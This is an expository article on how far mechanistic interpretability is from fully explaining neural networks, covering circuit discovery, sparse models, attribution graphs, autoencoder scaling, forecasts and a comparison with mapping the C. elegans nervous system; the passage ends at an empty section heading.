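Even a perfect dictionary of features would list only what a network represents, so researchers also need the circuits connecting those features to explain how the network gets from its input to its output. Since 2022, researchers have found simpler circuits and tested them more strictly, but the most complete explanations are of small models, including some trained specially to be easy to understand. Explanations of commercial models are partial, and each covers a single prompt.

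### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". On sentences the researchers generated from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

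They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these, called "name movers", copy a name to the output. Other heads detect that "John" appears twice, and a third group uses this to turn the name movers away from "John", leaving only "Mary" to copy. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all heads outside these 26 with averages, the gap between the two names' scores was still 87% of its normal size.

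When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the gap shrank by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but a computer search still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently, by up to 87% of the original gap. A cruder circuit without the backups had matched the model's normal performance about equally well, so a good match is weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

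The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. Ablating any one of them after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first left GPT-2 small unable to do the task. The researchers' diagram of 26 attention heads therefore omits a part of the model that the task requires, even though the task can be described in one sentence.

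The circuit did support a useful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead did not have this effect. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

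### Stricter tests

A circuit is sufficient for a task if the network can still do the task when researchers ablate everything else. It is necessary if ablating only the circuit stops the network from doing it. The name movers weren't necessary, since the backups could replace them.

How strict these tests are depends on what researchers substitute for the ablated activations. Wang and colleagues used average activations over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps everything the sentences have in common, so the circuit doesn't have to explain those shared features. Averaging over all the training text removes much more, which makes the test stricter.

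Suppose a component outputs 5 whenever a name should come next and 0 otherwise. Every sentence in the task needs a name next, so the component's average over those sentences is 5, and freezing it at 5 changes nothing. If a name comes next at only 2% of positions in ordinary text, the component's average over that text is 0.1. Freezing it at 0.1 removes the information that a name should come next, and a circuit that leaves the component out will probably fail.

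A circuit can be both necessary and sufficient even if researchers are wrong about what its parts do. *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test for such errors, developed around the same time by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Suppose a network reports whether either of its first two numbers is above 3, and someone claims that one part only checks whether the first number is. That part should then treat 5 and 8 alike, so researchers can run the network on an input that starts with 5 and give the part the activation it had on an input that starts with 8. Parts that supposedly don't matter get activations from random inputs. Researchers work back from the output to the input, making as many of these swaps at once as the explanation allows, and measure how well the network performs. If the part actually stores the number itself and something later depends on its size, performance will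 drop.

Redwood Research prefers real activations to averages because an average may be a value that the network never produces. For example, a component that is always +1 or −1 may have an average of 0. Replacing it with 0 changes the network in an unnatural way and removes any variation that the behaviour depended on. But Redwood acknowledges that even causal scrubbing can't catch every wrong explanation.

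### Models with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to get simpler circuits by changing how they train the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

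The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an automatic procedure looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it when every other node was fixed at its average value over the training text. A node is a single neuron or channel (one of the numbers that layers and heads pass along), which is much smaller than an attention head. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

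One of the simplest circuits has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double, as Python requires. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer combines the two. Every attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each position so far, and copies more of a position's "value" the better its key matches. In this circuit the query is constant, the key comes from the neuron that detects quotation marks, and the value comes from the neuron that distinguishes them. With numbers chosen for illustration, the head would process the unfinished code `print("hello` as follows:

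| Token | Match between key and query | Share of attention | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | under 1% | 0 |
| `("` | 5 | 99% | +1 |
| `hello` | 0 | under 1% | 0 |

The head outputs about +0.99, which raises the score of a double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the value would have been −1 and the output about −0.99, which favours a single mark.

This comes much closer to a complete explanation than the indirect-object circuit does, because it includes the neurons and accounts for each step. However, it is complete only for this task. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network, and some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training text.

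A second circuit, which decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two, shows that such an explanation can predict mistakes. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

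The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each, and chose ones that looked simple. To get a clean diagram of the bracket circuit, they also removed some components they judged redundant. They thought it would be hard to trace that circuit, and perhaps the third one, without already knowing which task to look at. Their circuits also don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Using activations from random text for the supposedly irrelevant nodes was much harder than using averages, and activations that should have been interchangeable often weren't. They argue that unnatural average values should usually make a circuit look worse, so averages are unlikely to make it look much better than it is.

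Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites this work as evidence of progress since 2022. The indirect-object circuit has over two dozen heads with 64 channels each, while a sparse model handles a task of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Part of this large difference comes from changing the model rather than from understanding an existing one better. Gao acknowledges that this makes the comparison harder, and guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models.

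For now, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce this, but chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the few nonzero weights in these models are scattered irregularly. Gao and colleagues conclude that it will be infeasible to fully interpret frontier models this way, or to train interpretable frontier models from scratch. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope instead to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in ordinary models.

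Researchers made a first attempt to connect sparse and ordinary models by training one of each together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Researchers can therefore use a channel in the sparse model to find and change matching information in an ordinary one, but these tests don't show that the ordinary model processes the information through the same circuit. Both tests also used models with only four layers.

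A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines whether single weights make sense outside circuits that researchers have picked out. This matters because Gao's essay concedes that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. The follow-up reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models used for comparison, including Pythia-70m. This result makes sparse models look more promising as objects of study, but the paper leaves finding equally clear parts in ordinary models to future work.

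### Attribution graphs

Anthropic developed a method that works on commercial models but explains less of what happens inside them. *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025 in the company's online series Transformer Circuits Thread, introduces the attribution graph. This diagram shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few active features, but it predicts the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs instead of reproducing activations at one point. They then run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They take the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions, from the original model without explaining them.

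Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph might show that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to raise the score of "Austin". A researcher still has to work out what the features stand for and group them. The researcher can then test this explanation by changing those features in the original model, for example by replacing the Texas features with another state's to see whether the answer changes to that state's capital.

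The transcoder never predicts the MLP layers' output exactly, so researchers add the difference to the graph as error terms. These make the graph add up to the model's real output, but nobody knows what they represent or what caused them. If the transcoder has no feature for some rare concept, any influence the concept has is included in an error term.

Small errors also accumulate along a chain of steps. If 17% of the influence on each step comes from error terms, only 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or about 57%, of the influence along a three-step chain runs entirely through features. Measured graphs show a similar drop. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post about speeding up the labelling, reports average scores for simplified graphs of two circuits about capitals. About 83% of the influence on the parts of the graph came from parts with an explanation, but only 53%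 of the influence on the output passed entirely through such parts. Some of the remaining influence may be missing because of the simplification rather than error terms.

Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, notes that the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits, which suggests that some of the model's processing doesn't depend on the language. But Anthropic's companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread estimates that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its examples are successes.

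Explaining a quarter of the prompts is a respectable result for a commercial model, but it doesn't mean that researchers understand a quarter of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it could help explain why the model gave a particular answer but can't establish what the model would do in general.

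Gao and colleagues note that researchers have to calculate the influences between features prompt by prompt to get clean circuits, because the general connections, which could in principle be read directly from the weights, are too noisy. They also point out that the original method doesn't fully explain why an attention head attends to one position rather than another. Later work at Anthropic made progress on this but usually didn't find simple circuits, because computations are spread over several heads.

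### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary trained model into simpler parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a complete language model for the first time. They trained the model, which has four layers and 67 million weights, on a large collection of general text.

The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, plus a small remainder. Each piece reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction in its output. In the hand-set network that finds the second-largest of two numbers, one matrix is a single such piece. The four weights between its neurons are −1, +1, +1 and −1. Together they read the difference between the two neurons, which is the first number, x, then subtract x from one neuron and add it to the other. This is easier to understand than four separate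 weights, and splitting a language model into pieces is meant to simplify it in the same way.

A second network predicts which pieces the model needs for each token. Training pushes the number of needed pieces down while requiring that the output stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is wholly or partly removed. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, which could make them look irrelevant, but removing either one alone changes the score, so the method must count both as needed. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training uses random ones along with "adversarial" ones, which a search procedure selects to change the output as much as possible.

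The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces, of which the model used about 10,000. An average token needed 205. Many pieces had a recognisable role, such as activating on "and", "or" and "but". Pieces in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, which might help explain why circuits made of whole heads become so complicated. The method also avoided a common problem with feature dictionaries, which tend to split broad features into narrower ones as they grow. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the decomposition room for up to four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same.

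To see how much the pieces explain, researchers removed some of them and measured how well the model still predicted text. They then looked for the point in the original model's training when it had predicted equally well.

| What stays in the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
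| The needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with a predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last two rows matter most for understanding because they show how the model performs with only the pieces that supposedly explain its output. With those alone, the typical probability it gives to the right token is 21–27% lower. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8–27% favourably with the 10% that OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 achieved, since they decomposed nearly a whole model and OpenAI replaced only one layer. But their model is tiny compared with GPT-4, and the two figures are percentages of very different amounts of training.

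The decomposition also fails when the search for damaging removals runs long enough. The difference between the original and altered models' predictions, measured as a KL divergence (zero when the predictions are identical), was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. That is plausible, because a search over thousands of unneeded pieces might find combinations that the model never uses. But someone who wants to rule out a hidden mechanism would need to know which of these failures are harmless.

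Even so, this is probably the most direct progress on ordinary language models. The researchers also used what they understood about the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons, which is harder with features that describe activations rather than weights. They haven't shown that the method works on a model close to the size of a commercial one.

### Tiny networks that nobody understands

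Even small networks can be hard to understand completely, as ARC's *AlgZoo* collection illustrates. Its networks, released during the debate over Nanda's and Gao's essays, have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and each performs a simple task such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models, and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

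ARC's researchers have only partly explained the 432-weight network. The neuron that roughly holds the largest number before the latest is paired with a second neuron, which holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. The two work almost independently of the rest. If the inputs are 3, 7 and 5, the pair holds 0 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 7 and 0. At every step, the two values add up to the largest number so far. The researchers built on this pair to explain three more neurons, but each description is only approximate, and the errors become more significant for the more complex neurons.

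ARC has set a challenge that is easier than full understanding. The goal is to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, at least as precisely as one could estimate it by testing the network on random lists with the same amount of computing. Testing on 10,000 lists typically gives an estimate that is off by about 0.2 percentage points. ARC easily met the challenge for the ten-weight network, but it would consider success on most of the larger networks in the collection a major research breakthrough.

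OpenAI's researchers could explain a circuit in a day, although their model was much larger than the 432-weight network that ARC can't explain. They only had to explain how a specially trained model does one clear-cut task, and could ignore nearly everything else in it. ARC wants to account for its whole network's performance, including the 4.7% of cases in which the network is wrong, and most of that network's neurons have many connections.

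Large language models can easily do *AlgZoo*'s tasks, so ARC considers understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models. This is reasonable if full understanding means accounting for everything a model does, but it is less clear that a method has to work on tiny networks before it can reveal anything important about big ones. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a sparse model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret. Tiny networks may therefore be hard to understand partly because they have to fit so much into a few neurons.

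## What progress measures imply about when understanding could be complete

Researchers have no score that would reach 100% when they completely understood a frontier model, which makes it harder to forecast when that will happen. Several existing scores are improving, but most could be perfect while much of the network remained unexplained. The best-studied trend, for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), seems to level off well short of complete understanding.

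### What a perfect score would mean

| Measure | A perfect score would mean | Would understanding be complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features found | The dictionary lists every feature | No, it leaves out how the network computes with them |
| Reconstruction error | The dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly | No, the entries might not mean anything |
| How well written explanations predict activations | The network works equally well when the predictions replace its activations | Partly, since people would know when each feature activates but not how the weights bring this about |
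| Circuit size at equal faithfulness | There is no 100%, only a smallest possible circuit for each task | Only if the circuits covered everything the network does |
| Largest model explained | People have explained a frontier model | Yes, if "explained" means completely |

The number of features is hard to interpret because there may be no fixed total. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that SAE features are not the only way to divide up a model's activity. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a position on a circle. One SAE might cover the circle with 12 entries and another with 24, and neither number is the right one. If only one entry is active at a time, the larger dictionary cuts the average squared error on this concept from about 2.3% to 0.6%. The feature count and the reconstruction error both improve, although the SAE has found no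 new concept. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies whether SAEs could use up their capacity on such finer divisions and so miss other features.

Written explanations are a better test if the score also counts false alarms. In their 2024 paper on SAEs, Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop". If a text contains "stop" 100 times and only 20 of these follow "don't" or "can't", that explanation catches all 20 cases but raises 80 false alarms.

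Replacing the real activations with predicted ones exposes such mistakes, because the false alarms disrupt the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, using short token patterns as explanations. The patterns explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens could, though that is a weak baseline, and results improved with larger dictionaries. The patterns were too simple to describe most concepts, so the experiment mainly shows that the test is practical.

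Smaller circuits are easier to understand, but circuit size doesn't show how many circuits are left. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of them, interacting in complex ways. OpenAI's researchers took about a day to explain each circuit they studied by hand. At that rate, a million circuits would take one researcher about 4,000 working years, or a thousand researchers about four. But those circuits came from small models trained to be simple, and the estimate leaves out interactions between circuits.

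### When the strictest tests all give zero

The strongest measures don't yet show any trend. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that the strongest measures the field can come up with "give a score of precisely zero" for every existing method. Researchers therefore use weaker measures and hope to move to stronger ones as their methods improve. The zeros can't be used to estimate when understanding could be complete, because a field could get them whether it is a year away from success or will never succeed.

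Researchers could make great progress while still scoring zero on a strict test, then start passing it quite suddenly. Suppose a network has 1,000 parts, and the test counts the network as explained only if the explanations of all 1,000 are right. If each explanation independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of passing is practically zero. At 99% it's still only about one in 23,000, but at 99.9% it is 37%. Someone who saw only the share of explanations that were right might wrongly think that 99% was nearly finished.

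Gao compares progress in reverse-engineering to progress in AI capabilities, which has been very fast even though AGI is hard to define. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can measure progress, but it doesn't help much in predicting when understanding could be complete, since the old trend line stops being informative each time researchers adopt a stricter measure. Gao also sees an incentive problem, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than earlier papers that met a weaker one. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

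One strict measure of progress is the size of the largest model that researchers fully understand. The largest that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, about 35 doublings short of a trillion. If that size doubled every year, researchers would understand a trillion-weight model around 2061, and if it doubled every two months, they would need about six years. A single measurement can't show which rate is more realistic. The starting point is also larger if partial explanations count, because Bushnaq and colleagues partly explained a model with 67 million weights, only 14 doublings from a trillion.

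*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) tries to make explanations easier to score by defining their quality in terms of faithfulness and complexity. Researchers could then look for the simplest explanation that is faithful enough, and compare different methods on the same scale. This could fix a weakness of comparisons between circuits, but the framework is a way to measure progress and doesn't provide a trend for estimating when understanding could be complete.

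*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 84 partly artificial circuits with 163 labelled components. AI agents observe a component, form a hypothesis about what it does and test it by intervening. The agents produced useful explanations, and none of the four language models used was best at everything. A perfect score would still cover only part of reverse-engineering a network, because the agents start with a circuit that someone has already found, and the circuits average about two labelled components each.

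### The scaling law for sparse autoencoders

SAEs are the main case where researchers have a curve they can extrapolate. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4 and fitted this formula to the results:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the reconstruction error, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 1. The dictionary has n entries, of which k are active at a time. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is the irreducible term, or floor, which doesn't depend on n at all. With 32 active entries, the formula becomes roughly:

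L = 1.49 × n^(−0.1626) + 0.199

The figures below apply it to a dictionary of 16.8 million entries, about the size of the paper's largest, and to bigger ones that nobody has trained.

| Entries in the dictionary | Error that more entries can remove | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.249 |
| 85 billion | 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.224 |
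| No limit | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 |

Halving the removable error takes about 71 times as many dictionary entries and lowers the total error by only a sixth. Halving the total error would mean reaching 0.15, which is below the floor, so no dictionary is large enough if the formula holds.

Training compute grows even faster than the dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to fully train an SAE rises with dictionary size n roughly as n^0.65, so a dictionary 71 times larger needs about 16 times as many tokens. If the compute per token is proportional to the number of entries, the larger SAE takes about 1,100 times as much compute in total. A team whose compute doubled every year would have to wait about ten years to train it. Gao and colleagues hope that designs that use only part of the dictionary for each token could greatly reduce the compute needed, but this wouldn't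 lower the floor.

Letting more entries be active lowers the floor slightly, from 0.199 with 32 entries to 0.177 with 128. To halve it this way, an SAE would need more than 110,000 active entries, far outside the range where the formula applies. With that many active, the description would also no longer be sparse, and people would find it much harder to read.

The formula is better understood as a prediction about dictionaries people might actually train, since an infinite dictionary could reconstruct everything. It also comes from a single layer of one model, and other layers may behave differently.

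### What the unexplained remainder contains

Researchers could ignore the floor if it were only random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what SAEs fail to reconstruct in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The paper splits the error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the original activations and a nonlinear part that it can't. The linear part was about half of the error, though this varied a lot between SAEs.

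Some of the linear part probably consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. If an SAE has no entry for boats, its error on pictures of boats will tend to point in the boat direction, which a linear formula can capture. The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, but in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size, even in dictionaries many times larger.

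The nonlinear part also seems to differ in kind from the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each part, the nonlinear part's SAE had a higher error and found features that were harder to interpret. But removing the nonlinear part damaged the model's predictions about as much, relative to its size, as removing the linear part. This is evidence that the nonlinear part isn't just noise the model ignores.

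Engels and colleagues kept the same dictionary but chose the active entries for each input with a slower, more careful search, which reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. Adding information from SAEs on earlier parts of the model reduced it more. The remaining error may therefore be partly explainable, but researchers will probably need more than larger dictionaries.

One possible reason is that SAEs use straight directions to describe curved patterns. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this with 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they measured how curved the activations were and the number of independent ways the activations varied locally. In the larger model, a measure of curvature alone accounted for 93% of the differences between layers in how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew.

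Activations in real models tend to be more curved where they also vary in more ways, so Zaher and colleagues created 150 artificial datasets to control the two separately. The number of ways the data varied mostly determined how quickly reconstruction error fell as the SAE dictionaries grew, while curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest size trained. When the data were completely flat, the SAEs reconstructed them almost perfectly.

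The circle for the time of year helps explain these results. Doubling the number of dictionary entries on a circle halves the gaps between neighbours. If a pattern varies in ten independent ways, halving the gaps takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many entries. Enlarging the dictionary might keep helping in principle, but so slowly that improvement appears to have stopped.

Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the floor in real models would persist with dictionaries of unlimited size. They could estimate it in only six layers. Among those, the more curved layers had higher floors. They also found that SAEs improved faster about five sixths of the way through the Gemma models than in the middle. OpenAI measured GPT-4 at the same relative depth, so its formula may be too optimistic about the middle layers.

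These findings make it unlikely that researchers can explain all of a model's activations just by training larger SAEs. A method that represents curved patterns directly might do better, so the rest may still be possible to understand. But researchers can't predict from the SAE curve when such a method will exist.

### How the date depends on the assumed total

Counting features gives more hopeful dates, but only because it relies on an assumed total. Amodei guessed a billion or more, even for a small model, while OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggests that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions. The table shows how long finding them all would take under two assumed rates of progress, starting from the roughly 30 million that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

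| Assumed total | Found by 2024 | Years if the number found doubles annually | Years if it grows tenfold annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 100 billion | 0.03% | 12 | 3.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.003% | 15 | 4.5 |

The finishing date could be as early as 2025 or as late as 2039. Even the starting figure is uncertain, because most entries in Anthropic's largest dictionary for this model were unused.

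A constant rate of growth may also be too optimistic. SAEs tend to learn common concepts first, so the concepts left to find become increasingly rare. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times in the text OpenAI used to train its largest SAE, which may be too few for the SAE to learn it.

The total number of features is also likely to grow while researchers are counting them. If the number found quadruples each year and the total stays at a billion, they need about 2.5 years to get from 30 million to all of them. If the total triples each year because they keep switching to the newest model, they need about 12 years. If the total triples and the number found only doubles, the share they have found shrinks every year. They could avoid this by continuing to study Claude 3 Sonnet, but a complete account of a 2024 model would help with current ones only as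 far as the findings carry over.

Larger models need larger dictionaries, and Gao and colleagues found that each increase in dictionary size also helps less in these models. In the formula for 32 active entries, the exponent is 0.1626, so halving the removable error takes about 71 times as many entries. If the exponent fell to 0.12 in a larger model, it would take about 320 times as many.

### Forecasts with dates

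Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, has made a much bolder forecast than these trends support. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast interview recorded soon after Amodei's essay, the host asked Ho when people would confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights. He replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" and invited listeners to hold him to it.

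Ho has a commercial interest in people believing this, because Goodfire depends on customers and investors who expect interpretability to work. Anthropic is one of those investors. Ho called himself "very biased" earlier in the interview, and he joked that in 2035 he would look back on how wrong his predictions had been.

He was more cautious in his reasons than in the date he gave. He said complete understanding might require researchers to rethink a network's basic units of computation, so his forecast seems to depend on a discovery not yet made. He also suggested measuring what percentage of a network people can reconstruct, then steadily improving the score. By OpenAI's formula, SAEs would stop improving on that measure with about a fifth of the variation unexplained. But Goodfire isn't relying only on SAEs, because Sharkey leads a group there that works on decomposing weights.

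An interviewer asked whether the work would ever end, given that models keep getting more complex. Ho agreed in part, but said that researchers use language models to label features, so the labels should improve as AI does. He added that Goodfire's methods had scaled well to R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Better labels would help, but they can't describe features missing from the dictionary.

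Other forecasts are later or concern easier goals. Amodei predicted a reliable way to diagnose problems, which might not require complete understanding. His range of 5 to 10 years, counted from April 2025, ends between 2030 and 2035, so Ho expects the harder goal sooner than Amodei expects the easier one. A supporter of ambitious work who commented on Gao's essay thinks a research direction is promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", possibly with a lot of help from AI.

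Before forecasters can bet on when a network will be fully understood, they need to agree on what would count. *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, a prediction-market question, shows how difficult this is even for a model from 2019. Despite its title, its rules don't allow a partial answer such as 50%. It resolves only when researchers generally agree that GPT-2 is "solved". One part of the rules defines this as sufficient understanding of the majority of the model's computations, while another requires full understanding across a broad range of tasks. The two standards could easily be met many years apart.

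## What forty years of mapping the worm C. elegans suggest

Research on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* offers another way to judge how long complete understanding of an artificial neural network might take. The worm's most studied form has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete map of its neurons and their connections, called a connectome, since 1986. They still can't faithfully simulate the whole nervous system or say what every neuron does. But their main obstacle was a lack of data, whereas anyone with an artificial network's weights can measure everything in it.

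### From the wiring diagram to simulations

Sydney Brenner and his colleagues began mapping the worm's nervous system in the 1970s by preserving worms, cutting them into thin slices and photographing the slices through an electron microscope. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* (2012) puts the number of connections at about 7,000. The 1986 wiring diagram had gaps, especially in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Some researchers filled these by assuming that the few neurons they had traced there were typical of the rest. Varshney, Chen and colleagues called this assumption unjustified in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) and published a more complete diagram. Other teams have since mapped both sexes and found that the wiring differs somewhat between individuals.

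A 2025 essay in Asterisk traces the attempts to turn the diagram into a working simulation. Two researchers modelled the worm's movement in 1991, and two more ambitious plans later that decade were never carried out. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. Nobody had measured the electrical properties of the worm's connections, so the group used machine learning to find values that produced the right response.

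In 2011 the OpenWorm project set out to build a complete, open-source simulation of the worm, mostly using data from dead worms. David Dalrymple started a parallel project at MIT, where he planned to control the neurons of living worms with light and record what happened. He wrote that year that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he gave up the project in 2012. OpenWorm still exists, but according to the essay it has made no substantial progress towards a realistic whole-brain simulation in ten years, because the data don't exist.

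In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023), 37 researchers, including some of the field's leaders, praise OpenWorm but conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along". Nobody had run experiments designed to collect the data a simulation needs. The OpenWorm team couldn't infer the neurons' properties from the worm's behaviour either, because many different sets of properties can produce the same behaviour.

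### What the diagram leaves out

The diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't reliably show a connection's sign (whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second) or its strength. Suppose neuron A connects to C directly and also through B, and every connection has strength 1. If all three connections are excitatory, a signal of 1 from A gives C a total input of 1 + 1 = 2. If B inhibits C instead, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, so the same diagram is compatible with both a strong response and no response.

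Researchers can use the genes each neuron expresses to estimate whether its connections excite or inhibit other neurons, but these estimates are sometimes wrong. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY because it also releases another.

Neurons also communicate outside synapses, the contact points that the diagram records. They release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect neurons they aren't connected to. Some of these chemicals change the animal's internal state, which changes what a circuit does. In crabs and lobsters, a group of about 30 neurons controls two stomach rhythms. Eve Marder and others found that certain chemicals can switch a neuron from the circuit for one rhythm to the circuit for the other without changing the wiring. Oliver Hobert, a worm researcher, compares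 a connectome to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not where they are driving.

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of how much this matters for the worm. The researchers used light to activate neurons one at a time in the heads of 113 worms, and recorded the other neurons with a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. Each worm received a stimulus every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, or about 80 at most. By combining data from all the worms, the researchers covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

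They then compared the responses with those predicted by a simulation based on the wiring, with the signs of the connections estimated from genes. Pairs with a direct connection were more likely to respond, and pairs predicted to respond strongly tended to do so. Overall, though, the predictions were poor. Their R², the usual measure of fit, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was below 0, meaning they were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair.

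Randi and colleagues next fitted the simulation's signs and strengths to the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor, so wrong signs and strengths couldn't fully explain the mismatch. The fit was also somewhat better in mutant worms that can't properly release many of the drifting chemicals. In 53 pairs of neurons, one neuron reliably affected the other in normal worms but not in the mutants, which suggests that these pairs communicate entirely outside synapses.

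The atlas predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the wiring did. But it was measured in immobilised worms whose genetic modifications made them less active than normal ones. The experiments also activated only one neuron at a time, so they couldn't show how signals combine. If a neuron responds only when two others are active together, activating either one alone would show no connection.

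### Where the field stands in 2026

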